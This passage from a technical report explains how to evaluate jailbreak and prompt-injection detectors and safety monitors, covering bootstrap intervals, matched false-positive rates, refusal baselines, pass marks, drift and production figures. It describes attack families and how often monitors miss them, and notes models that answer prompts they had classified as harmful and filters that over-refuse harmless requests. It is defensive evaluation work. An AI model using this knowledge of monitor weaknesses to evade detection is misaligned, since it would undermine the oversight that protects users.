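These intervals assume the prompts are independent. Five hundred attacks built from one template are not, because a detector that misses one will probably miss most of the others. Harmless prompts can have the same problem if one user sends many similar requests.

A bootstrap can account for such groups. An ordinary bootstrap draws prompts at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until it has a new set of the same size. It recalculates the result on that set, repeats both steps perhaps 2,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the 95% confidence interval. A bootstrap by family draws whole attack families instead of single prompts.

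MTK's average detection rate on Llama-2 is 57%. Resampling prompts within each of the 12 families gives an interval of roughly 54% to 60%, while resampling whole families gives roughly 40% to 73%. The narrower interval describes uncertainty about these 12 families only. The wider one is a better guide to how the average might change with a different selection of families, although it still can't be used to predict detection of a new kind of attack. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests how language models play strategic games, similarly found that resampling whole groups of related trials made its intervals for individual models about four times as wide.

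Each repetition of the bootstrap should also resample the calibration prompts and set the threshold again before measuring detection. With a fixed threshold, the interval for the detection rate of SAA on Llama-2 would be about 9% to 14%, even though a slightly different calibration set might have led to nearly complete detection.

For detectors with a reference set, researchers should repeat the whole procedure with many seeds and report the range for each attack family. Three runs are too few to find occasional failures. If one reference set in ten makes the detector miss a family, three draws will all avoid the problem 73% of the time, and twenty draws 12% of the time.

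## Comparing a detector with simpler alternatives

A detector with a good detection rate at a well-chosen threshold may still not be worth building, because something simpler might catch just as many attacks. For example, Wang and colleagues' naive Bayes classifier did nearly as well as activation probes on familiar datasets. Other alternatives are an existing guard model, a general chat model asked to classify the prompt, and the protected model's own refusals.

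### Equal false-positive rates

Suppose detector A catches 80 of 100 attacks and flags 150 of 1,000 harmless prompts, while detector B catches 65 attacks and flags 20 harmless prompts. If A catches only 45 attacks once its threshold is raised so that it also flags 20 harmless prompts, then B is the better detector at that false-positive rate, and A's higher catch rate came from flagging more prompts overall.

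If one system returns only a label, researchers can adjust the other's threshold until both have the same false-positive rate. If neither returns a score, the comparison is clear only when one system catches at least as many attacks as the other with no more false positives.

Fomin compared the activation probe from the leave-one-dataset-out tests with Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard 3, and Llama-3.1-8B as a judge. The table shows detection rates for four kinds of attack. Each "matched" row gives the probe's results at the false-positive rate of the system above it.

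| Detector | False positives | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, default threshold | 6.8% | 69.7% | 71.2% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% |
| Probe, matched | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe, matched | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
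| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| Probe, matched | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

At its default threshold, the probe seems better than Prompt Guard 2 at catching jailbreaks (71.2% to 48.5%), but it flags 17 times as many harmless prompts. At the same false-positive rate, Prompt Guard 2 catches 48.5% of jailbreaks and the probe catches 20.4%. Prompt Guard 2 also does better on indirect injections, although Fomin writes in the summary that probes lead there. The probe stays ahead of Llama Guard on jailbreaks and injections but does much worse on harmful requests, which Llama Guard's developers trained it to detect.

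The probe's results at 0.4% may be too low, because one strict threshold may not suit all 17 separately trained probes. Prompt Guard 2's 100% on password extraction is also doubtful. All the password-extraction prompts include the same system message telling the model not to reveal a password, and the password datasets contain no harmless prompts with that message. Prompt Guard 2 may have flagged the system message rather than the extraction attempt.

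Fomin also tested two prompt-injection detectors based on DeBERTa, a small language model often used to classify text. Deepset's detector caught at least 96% of each kind of attack, but it also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. ProtectAI's detector flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts and caught 73.6% of jailbreaks, more than the probe caught at a similar false-positive rate. However, it caught only 8% of indirect injections and none of the plain harmful requests.

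### The model's own refusals as a baseline

Most chat models already refuse many harmful requests, so a developer can treat each refusal as a flag and measure detection and false-positive rates as with any other detector. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (2026), Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar compared activation-based detectors with this baseline on 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

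The 38 detectors, called readers, differ in their method, their training data and the token at which they read the activations. Half used the last token of the user's instruction, and half used the last token before the reply. One method, Latent Guard, comes from earlier research. It measures whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average for harmful examples or for harmless ones.

The test set contained 1,712 harmful prompts reworded to look harmless and 536 harmless prompts reworded to look harmful. Some harmful requests used slang or technical terms, some came with a persuasive justification, and some were placed inside a jailbreak. The harmless prompts were ordinary requests that were placed inside a jailbreak or had alarming words added, as in a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

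The researchers also tested classifiers that see only the text. TF-IDF counts words and word pairs, giving less weight to those that appear in many prompts. Sentence embeddings represent a prompt's meaning as a list of numbers, which a small classifier then uses. Both used the same training examples as the probes. Llama Guard 3 received no extra training.

For each of the 15 models, the comparison worked as follows:

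1. Send all the prompts to the model and count how many harmless ones it refuses. The median was 4.5%, or about 24 prompts.
2. Set each detector's threshold so that it flags the same number of harmless prompts.
3. Compare the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags with the share that the model refuses.

The false-positive rate varied by model, from 1.3% for Qwen2.5-14B to 15.5% for Llama-3-8B. The table shows median detection rates over the 15 models. A "clear" difference is one whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

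| Detector | Harmful prompts caught | Models where it clearly beat refusal | Models where it was clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, end of instruction | 22.5% | 0 | 13 |
| TF-IDF | 23.9% | 1 | 11 |
| Linear probe, end of instruction | 31.5% | 1 | 1 |
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% | – | – |
| Sentence embeddings, logistic regression | 32.7% | 2 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% | 9 | 2 |
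| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% | 12 | 0 |

On prompts like those in the training data, the activation readers had AUROCs of at least 0.998 and TF-IDF had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, so an ordinary test would have shown little difference between them. On the reworded prompts, Latent Guard applied at the end of the instruction had a lower AUROC than TF-IDF on every model. The linear probe did about as well as sentence embeddings overall, but better on persuasive prompts.

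The best result in the table, a median of 44% against 32% for refusal, overstates the typical gain because the two medians come from different models. The median gain within a model was 7.4 percentage points.

#### Where the gain comes from

The last token before the reply is also where the model's decision to answer or refuse should be easiest to read. Mishra and colleagues tested whether the readers were detecting that decision by comparing pairs of models on prompts that one refused and the other answered. For models A and B, they calculated

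Π = π_A + π_B − 1

where π_A is the AUROC of A's reader for separating A's refusals from A's answers, and π_B is the same for B. If the two readers score prompts identically, Π must be 0. For example, if π_A is 0.7, then π_B is 0.3, because the prompts A refused are the ones B answered. Π is positive if each reader tends to follow its own model's decisions.

On the reworded prompts, Latent Guard's median Π was 0.05 at the end of the instruction and 0.42 just before the reply. The model's probability of starting its reply with a refusal phrase had a Π of 0.49. Readers with a Π of 0.25 or more had median gains of 4 to 10 points over refusal, while those at 0.18 or below gained at most 3. Readers built to detect the refusal decision caught 40% to 45% of harmful prompts, about the same as Latent Guard.

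Part of the gain comes from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched each reply for phrases from a fixed list. When asked for statistics showing that blondes are less intelligent, one model replied that no credible evidence supports the claim. That reply contains no listed phrase, so the researchers counted it as an answer, and a detector that flagged the prompt appeared to catch one the model had failed to refuse.

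A separate language model checked 135 replies to harmful prompts that the phrase search had counted as answers, and found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised versions or refusals that used other wording. The 135 replies were a general sample, not replies to the prompts that Latent Guard flagged. Mishra and colleagues also read the openings of 12 replies to prompts that it did flag. Three or four complied outright, so some of the gain appears to be real, though they don't know how much.

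The comparison also depends on which harmless prompts are used to match false-positive rates. When the researchers used only harmless prompts with alarming words, the linear probe at the end of the instruction had a detection rate 47 percentage points higher than refusal. At that threshold, however, the probe flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, while refusal flagged 4%. When the researchers matched the rates on these wrapped requests instead, the probe's detection rate was 8 points lower than refusal's.

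### Why copying refusal adds little protection

A detector protects users only when it catches an attack that the model would have answered. In this invented example, the model refuses 60 of 100 attacks, so a detector can help only with the 40 that the model answers. The two detectors being compared have the same false-positive rate.

| Detector | Flagged among the 60 refused | Flagged among the 40 answered | Detection rate | Attacks that still succeed |
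|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model's decision | 58 | 4 | 62% | 36 |
| Judges the request separately | 30 | 20 | 50% | 20 |

The detector with the lower detection rate prevents five times as many successful attacks. Luo and colleagues found a similar problem in a detector: most of the jailbreaks it caught would have failed anyway. This is another reason to report separate detection rates for failed and successful attacks, ideally using a judge that reads the whole reply to decide which attacks succeeded.

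Just before the reply, Latent Guard flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the model refused and 18% of those that the model answered, similar to the first row of the example. An attack that gets the model to answer is also likely to lower this detector's score.

Using a separate model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Llama Guard 3 caught 19% of the answered prompts, about the same share as Latent Guard. For each of the three models examined, between 366 and 568 of the 750 persuasive prompts got past the model's refusals, Llama Guard, and Latent Guard at both positions.

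A commercial service called Jev did much better, catching 66.8% of the harmful prompts at the same false-positive rates, including 52% of those the models answered. Jev takes a written definition of harm and returns the probability that a prompt meets it. Its developer, TypeSafe, hasn't disclosed its size or training data, so it may have been trained on the test prompts, and the cost of running a similar system is hard to estimate. But the result suggests that prompts contain more evidence of harm than the other detectors found.

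### Asking a general model for a verdict

The most direct alternative to a specialised detector is to ask a chat model whether a prompt is harmful. The answer can depend heavily on the instructions given to the model. Fomin tested four versions of the instructions with Llama-3.1-8B on 10,054 prompts, a mix of indirect injections and harmless text.

| Instructions to the judge | Injections caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
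|---|---|---|
| Basic request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection as a threat | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Assigns the role of security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Naming the threat in the judge's instructions raised detection and lowered false positives. The security-analyst instructions caught the most injections, but they flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. The activation probe caught 68.2% of injections with a false-positive rate of 3.4%, clearly beating the judge whose instructions included examples. Testing the judge with only one set of instructions could have made it look almost useless or better than the probe, depending on the set.

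Fomin points out that each version of the judge gives only one pair of error rates. But with an open model, researchers could use the probability of the "unsafe" verdict as a score, as they do with Llama Guard, and choose a threshold.

#### The BELLS benchmark

Larger general models did well on BELLS, a benchmark from CeSIA, a French AI-safety centre. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five specialised systems with six general models. According to CeSIA's *BELLS Leaderboard*, the general models received a short instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign by answering 0 or 1.

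The dataset had 990 direct prompts, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. The jailbreaks used fictional stories, the automated attack PAIR, and encodings such as Base64. The table shows seven of the 11 systems. NeMo counts as specialised, although it is GPT-3.5 with a detailed prompt.

| System | Type | Harmful jailbreaks caught | Direct harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | BELLS score |
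|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | general | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| DeepSeek V3 | general | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large | general | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | specialised | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | specialised | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | specialised | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | specialised | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

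The headings of the paper's two detection columns appear to be swapped. Its results by harm category show that LLM Guard missed nearly all the direct requests, so the table above follows those results.

The BELLS score combines the three rates:

score = 0.25 × jailbreak detection + 0.25 × direct detection + 0.5 × (1 − FPR)

A system that flags nothing scores 0.5. All six general models scored higher than every specialised system, but Mistral Large led NeMo by only 0.005, far less than the uncertainty in either score. The ranking also depends on the weights. LLM Guard caught more jailbreaks than DeepSeek V3 and had fewer false positives, but scored lower because it missed direct requests, which it wasn't designed to detect.

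GPT-4 caught more of both kinds of harmful prompt than NeMo and Lakera Guard did, and it flagged fewer harmless ones. Its advantage therefore doesn't depend on matching the detectors' false-positive rates or on how much weight each kind of prompt gets. However, GPT-4's measured false-positive rate may be slightly too low, because GPT-4 did the initial labelling and people systematically checked only the borderline and harmful prompts.

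The false-positive rate also leaves out harmless requests in jailbreak form. A blog post on the study, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, says specialised systems often flagged these, including a request for a hot chocolate recipe. One commenter objected that the harmless prompts were too easy to show whether general models are overcautious, and suggested testing the models on prompts that tend to be refused unnecessarily.

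#### Newer comparisons

The BELLS tests took place in early 2025, and a newer edition, *BELLS-O*, gives a more mixed result. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who say they are not guardrail vendors, measured detection, false positives, speed and cost for 33 systems from 17 developers, including Llama Guard 4, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The best specialised systems and the best general models both caught 93% to 96% of plain harmful requests and replies, with similarly low false-positive rates. The typical specialised system was about five times as fast. General models did better on jailbreaks, with a higher median detection rate on three of four datasets and a lower median false-positive rate. For prompt injection, the two best systems were specialised detectors.

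Waibl and colleagues keep the four measurements separate instead of combining them into one score. They exclude a system if another is at least as good on every measurement and better on at least one. This shows which systems a developer can rule out, but it doesn't replace a comparison at equal false-positive rates. A median for each class can also hide a specialised detector that beats most general models.

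The new jailbreak dataset includes harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, which the old score did not count. But the 300 harmless prompts in the main moderation test are deliberately unambiguous, so false-positive rates there may be lower than on real traffic. The researchers also left out attacks optimised against a particular model, such as those made by GCG or PAIR, and used only typical examples of the jailbreak patterns they included.

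Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* also reports both kinds of error, but it is less independent. Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently, but it produced the report in partnership with Nvidia, which makes several of the guard models tested. The report covers guard models and two general models, tested on 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest.

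The headline result is an average F1, but the separate charts of detection and specificity (the share of harmless prompts that a system lets through) are more informative. Nvidia's guard models ran with Nvidia's own templates, while Artificial Analysis wrote the policies for some competitors that accept them, including ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian. Artificial Analysis published its wording, but Fomin's results with the judge suggest that other wordings could have changed the scores.

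### When a specialised detector is the better choice

Cost may determine which detector a service uses if it checks every prompt. A commenter on the BELLS post estimates that using a model to monitor itself roughly doubles the computing cost. Another commenter replied that a smaller model from the same developer might add only about 10%, but nobody had tested this. In BELLS-O, using closed frontier models for jailbreak detection costs 10 to 100 times as much as using specialised systems. An activation probe adds almost nothing to the computing cost.

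Speed matters because users may have to wait for the detector's result before they see a reply. A probe can finish before the main model writes its first word, and a small guard model can run alongside the main model. A large general model used as the detector may cause a delay that users notice.

Unlike a probe, a separate guard model works with closed commercial models, and an update to the protected model doesn't change its scores. It may also recognise harm when an attack has changed the protected model's decision. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, no type of rewording lowered Llama Guard 3's AUROC by more than 0.03. But at its default threshold, it flagged only 11% of persuasive rewordings of requests it had caught in plain form, so a developer would need to adjust the threshold to benefit from the stable AUROC.

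Asking the same model to classify the prompt in a separate request can also help. Mariaccia and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's classifications were inconsistent with its behaviour on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than half. In some of these cases, the model answered a prompt it had classified as harmful, so acting on the classification would have blocked the reply.

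A developer can combine the two approaches by running a detector that needs little compute on every prompt and sending only the flagged prompts to a general model. If the detector flags 50,000 of a million prompts, the general model processes only 5% of the traffic. The general model can clear some false positives, but it can't recover attacks that the detector missed. Whether the combination is worthwhile depends on how many attacks it catches compared with either system alone at the same overall false-positive rate.

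## Moving from a preliminary result to a validated one

Even if a detector has a well-chosen threshold and beats simpler alternatives, its result is still preliminary if the data used to test it also guided the developer's choices. A validated evaluation tests the detector again after the developer has stopped making changes. The table compares the two stages.

| | Preliminary evaluation | Validated evaluation |
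|---|---|---|
| Detector | Developers can still adjust it | Frozen, along with any reference prompts |
| Threshold | None, or one tuned on the test prompts | Set on separate harmless prompts, then frozen |
| Metric | Often AUROC, sometimes picked from several | Named beforehand, usually detection at a stated false-positive limit |
| Pass mark | None | Fixed beforehand |
| Data | Public datasets that also served in development | New prompts from other sources or a later period |
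| Who runs the test | The developer | Someone else, or the developer with materials that let others repeat it |
| A poor result | May never appear | Published in the same detail as a good one |

Without these rules, developers can overstate performance without meaning to. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a detector on 100 attacks, and each version would catch 70% of attacks in the long run. The measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 1.87 standard deviations above average, or 79%, but it will catch only about 70% of new attacks. Versions tested on the same attacks tend to make similar errors, which makes the overstatement smaller. But a developer who can also choose among metrics, thresholds and datasets has more chances to get a high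 score by luck.

A pass mark is only useful if the test has enough attacks. If the pass mark is 80% detection and the test has 40 attacks, a detector that really catches 75% of attacks has a 30% chance of passing, and one that really catches 85% has a 14% chance of failing. With 400 attacks, the weaker detector's chance of passing drops to about 1%, and the better one's chance of failing drops to below 1%. Researchers should therefore set a minimum number of attacks when they set the pass mark.

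### A monitor that missed its pass mark

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), a separate study from the one on jailbreak judges, applied a fixed pass mark to monitors in four settings. The monitor with the highest AUROC, 0.957, combined a text classifier with an activation probe to detect high-stakes inputs, not jailbreaks.

The design is nevertheless a good model for testing jailbreak detectors:

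1. State what the monitor should detect, when it makes its decision and what counts as one case.
2. Divide the data into training, calibration and test sets, keeping versions of the same case together.
3. Train the monitor and freeze it.
4. Use only negative calibration cases (those the monitor should let through) to set two thresholds. One should give 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 5%, and the other that it is at most 10%.
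5. Run the test once. To pass, the monitor has to detect at least 80% of positive cases at each threshold and keep false positives within the limit.

The table shows the results for high-stakes inputs, including those for the two parts of the monitor on their own.

| Monitor | AUROC | Detection at the 5% limit | Measured false positives | Detection at the 10% limit | Measured false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
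| Text only | 0.940 | 37.8% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 5.0% |
| Activations only | 0.945 | 50.0% | 1.0% | 64.6% | 2.0% |
| Both | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |

The combined monitor failed at both limits. It still did better than the text classifier, especially at the 5% limit, where its detection rate was 26 percentage points higher.

However, the measured false-positive rates are far below the limits, so the monitor's thresholds were stricter than the limits required. This happened because the calibration set was small. With only 69 negative cases, the rule in step 4 puts the 5% threshold at the highest calibration score and the 10% threshold at the third-highest. The more common rule, which matches the false-positive rate to the limit on average, would have used the third-highest score for the 5% limit. Detection at that threshold would have been 74%, closer to the pass mark but still below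 it.

The monitor might have passed with a larger calibration set. Under the normal model, an AUROC of 0.957 corresponds to about 78% detection at a true false-positive rate of 5% and 87% at 10%, so the monitor might have passed at 10% and would have been close to the pass mark at 5%. But these are predictions, and the pass mark applied to the monitor with its original thresholds. Gao would need new test data to find out whether a recalibrated version passes.

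The pass mark has two other limitations. Although it was set before the detection rates were calculated, Gao had seen earlier results on this benchmark and so calls the analysis retrospective. The 80% figure was also chosen as a rule for this project rather than derived from the consequences of errors. A developer who expects attacks to do great harm might need a much higher mark.

#### Why a late improvement doesn't count

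Another monitor in the study predicted whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request before it began to reply. The version that used only activations detected 77.8% of refusals at the 10% false-positive limit, just short of the target. Gao then tried a training method that focuses on low false-positive rates. Detection rose to 81.1% and false positives fell from 8.7% to 6.7%, but AUROC dropped from 0.934 to 0.918.

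That would have met the target at the 10% limit, but Gao had already seen the test results, so reports it only as exploratory. The caution was justified, because a similar version for the 5% limit, finalized before its own test, lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

#### Two tests planned in advance

For the other two settings, Gao fixed the procedure before generating the test data. One monitor read the activations of an AI agent in AgentDojo just after the agent received an injected instruction, and predicted whether the agent would carry it out. The plan required at least 40 positive cases. The test produced 38, so Gao labelled the result as insufficient data instead of running more cases to reach 40.

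At the 5% limit, the activation monitor caught 2 of the 38. At the 10% limit, it flagged 14 of 75 negative cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a rate at least that high would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The threshold evidently failed to transfer to the test cases, as the Dolly thresholds failed to transfer to real users' prompts.

The last setting used agents that operate business software through a web browser. The monitor's AUROC was 0.874, but there were only 23 independent negative cases for calibration. The calculation that gave a minimum of 299 harmless prompts for a 1% limit gives 59 cases for a 5% limit and 29 for a 10% limit, so 23 was too few even for the 10% limit. Gao therefore set no threshold and reported no detection rate. A monitor without a threshold flags nothing, so its false-positive rate is technically 0%, but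 Gao doesn't count that as a success.

The AgentDojo test also shows why step 1 has to define what counts as a case. Each case was a set of ten attempts at the same task, and a false positive on any safe attempt counted against the monitor. If a monitor has a 5% chance of flagging each safe attempt, independently of the others, it will flag at least one in a set of ten safe attempts about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The same arithmetic applies to a jailbreak detector that checks every message in a conversation, so a test of single prompts doesn't directly measure how often the detector would interrupt harmless conversations.

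Readers can use Gao's materials to recalculate the reported figures from saved scores. The materials don't regenerate the agents' behaviour or retrain the monitors, so repeating the full study independently would take much more work.

### Testing on prompts from later months

New test data can come from a later period as well as from a different source. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, built a dataset for this purpose with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. They drew on three collections:

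- JailbreakChat was a website where people posted jailbreak templates and voted on them. The researchers used 188 archived copies of the site to follow the votes on 76 templates. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random, favouring templates that had many votes or were gaining them quickly. This gave about 3,000 jailbreaks.
- JailbreakHub contains dated prompts from forums such as Reddit and Discord. Many of its jailbreak labels didn't suit the study, so the researchers relabelled the prompts, largely by hand, and kept about 900.
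- WildChat supplied harmless prompts that real users had sent during the same months. The researchers read 1,200 that had led to toxic replies and found 54 jailbreaks among them.

Most of the jailbreaks were templates with a blank for a request, so the researchers filled each template with a different harmful one. The dates for most of the attacks are therefore estimates of when a template was popular, not records of when somebody sent it to a chatbot.

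The detector was Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned to label prompts. Piet and colleagues trained one version on the first month only and left it unchanged. They retrained other versions every week and tested each on the following week's prompts. The retraining used either correct labels, as if a person had checked every prompt, or the detector's own labels from the week before.

The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed (the false-negative rate) at two false-positive rates.

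| Detector | Missed at 1% false positives | Missed at 0.1% | Last month only, at 1% | Last month only, at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 2.0% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly with correct labels | 0.2% | 0.3% | – | – |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the miss rate of the detector that was trained only once rose from about 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Weekly retraining prevented nearly all of that increase, and retraining on the detector's own labels worked as well as retraining on correct ones.

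The tenfold difference at a false-positive rate of 1% is uncertain. Over ten training runs, the 95% interval for the detector trained once was 2.0% plus or minus 2 points, so its true average could be close to that of the retrained versions. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the difference is clear. The comparison also holds the false-positive rate fixed, whereas an operator would have to choose each threshold before seeing the next prompts.

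#### What retraining can and can't fix

The repeated templates probably explain much of the detector's success. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, so once a template had entered the training data, it would appear again with a different request. That may be realistic if most attackers copy popular jailbreaks, but it means the 0.2% miss rate measures how well the detector keeps up with gradual change in known kinds of attack, not how well it handles new ones.

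Piet and colleagues separately tested two kinds of jailbreak that were absent from the dataset, GCG and AutoDAN. The retrained detector caught only 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts. A second system, which checks whether a suspicious template also gets harmful answers to other requests, caught 59% and 40% of them, respectively. It was less accurate on the main dataset, so the researchers suggest using it to find new attacks that people can then add to the detector's training data.

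Retraining a detector on its own labels can also make it worse. When the researchers started with one week of labelled data instead of a month, the retrained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 2.0% for a version that was never retrained and 0.2% for one retrained on correct labels. A detector that starts with too little data makes more labelling mistakes, and retraining on those mistakes can reinforce them. A developer who uses this method should therefore have people check a sample of the new labels.

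Piet and colleagues released their code and data, so other researchers can repeat the test or use it on other detectors. They tested Meta's Prompt Guard, which missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Their own detector had the advantage of training on earlier prompts from the same collections.

### Figures from live use

Only the company that runs a chatbot can measure a detector on all of the chatbot's traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a measurement at Anthropic. The system screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. Both read the model's reply as well as the user's prompt, so the system isn't purely a prompt detector.

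The researchers ran the detector as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, scoring real queries without affecting users. It flagged 0.05% of queries.

They compare this with 0.38% for the first version of the system, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), but the comparison exaggerates the improvement because their reconstruction of the older design flagged only 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs flagged 0.038% and 0.036%, less than the final one. The clearest gain was in efficiency, as the final system needed only 3.5% as much extra computation as the older design.

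#### Why a flag rate isn't a false-positive rate

Nobody labelled all the production traffic, so some flags may have been correct. If π is the share of traffic that is harmful,

flag rate = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR

Suppose one query in 10,000 is harmful and the system catches 80% of them. Correct flags would then make up 0.008% of traffic, and the rest of the 0.05% flagged, or 0.042%, would be false positives. Because harmful queries are so rare, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, whatever the detection rate. This is useful evidence that the system rarely disrupts harmless users.

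The flag rate provides no evidence about misses, because a system that flagged nothing would have a rate of zero while missing every attack. The evidence on detection comes from people Anthropic invited to try to break the system. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. Those are rates of 0.005 and 0.019 per thousand attempts, but one weakness is too few to show how large the difference is.

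#### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for detecting prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini. The main text doesn't report how often the probes flag prompts in live use, but the tests include real users' prompts with personal information removed.

The researchers deliberately set thresholds using different kinds of data from the test data. For example, the ordinary prompts in the test were all about coding, but none of those used to set the threshold were. They trained each type of probe 100 times and picked the run that did best on the threshold-setting data, even when another run would have scored better on the test. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model they asked to classify the same prompts.

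| Test prompts | Error counted | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about cybersecurity | Flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless prompts | Flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attack requests | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that gradually become malicious | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
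| Attacks disguised by another model | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Neither system is better on every kind of prompt. The probe's results may be slightly optimistic, because Kramár and colleagues chose its design after comparing several on the test data. A rate of 0.7% on ordinary requests would mean 7,000 flags per million, far more than Anthropic's system produced. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the systems are built to detect different harms and the Gemini figure comes from a selected set of coding prompts. Kramár and colleagues also found that sending uncertain cases to a general model reduced the overall error.

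#### System cards

Companies also publish some detector results in the system cards or model cards for new models. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives false-negative rates for a filter that checks users' requests about restricted biology and chemistry.

| Requests | Missed when asked directly | Missed with prompt injection added |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology | 3% | 20% |
| Restricted chemistry | 0% | 12% |

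In its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI states that its filter refuses "almost all direct requests" for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. The card's table lists no false-positive rates beside its figures, so it doesn't show whether the filter lets harmless requests through.

Some jailbreak results in system cards measure the model's own behaviour rather than a detector's. The jailbreak section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports refusal rates for the model without the classifiers and other safeguards that OpenAI uses in production. It also separates results on a fixed set of attacks from results against attackers that change their approach after each reply, as detector evaluations should.

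#### Which figures can outsiders check?

The figures closest to real use are the hardest to verify, because companies can't simply publish their users' prompts.

| Figure | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Piet and colleagues: 0.2% of jailbreaks missed at 1% false positives | The full test, using the released code and data |
| Gao: 64% and 74% detection | The calculations from saved scores, but not the whole experiment |
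| Cunningham and colleagues: 0.05% of production traffic flagged | Not the figure itself, because the traffic is private |
| Kramár and colleagues: 0.7% of ordinary coding requests flagged | Not the figure itself, though some related experiments use open models and data |
| xAI: 3% of direct biology requests missed | Only a rough comparison, by sending similar requests to Grok |

An outsider who sends test prompts to a public chatbot may not know whether the detector or the model refused them. To show with 95% confidence that a system flags fewer than 0.05% of harmless prompts, an outsider would also need to send about 6,000 harmless prompts that resemble the service's real traffic and have none flagged. A company could get stronger evidence by letting an independent evaluator label a random sample of its traffic, including prompts that the detector didn't flag, under a confidentiality agreement.

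### Attackers who adapt

Detectors that pass fixed tests can fail against attackers who adapt to them, so a fixed test measures only how well a detector stops attackers who don't adapt. Piet and colleagues state that they assume attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. Results can also depend heavily on who the attackers are. For one of Anthropic's intermediate designs, participants in the company's reward programme found no jailbreak that worked on all the target questions, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

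## Reporting the result

A detection rate of 95% means little unless readers also know the false-positive rate, where the harmless prompts came from and which kinds of attack the test included. The proposed reporting standards below all come from research papers, so developers don't have to follow them unless a customer, conference or regulator insists.

### Detection at low false-positive rates

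One proposal comes from privacy research. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) studies attacks that try to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Such an attack scores each record and flags those above a threshold, as a jailbreak detector does with prompts. A true positive is a training record that the attack correctly flags.

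One simple attack guesses that an image was in the training data if the model's error on it is small. On a set with equal numbers of training images and other images, the attack was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the smallest errors, it was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no training images. It was much better at recognising images that were not in the training data.

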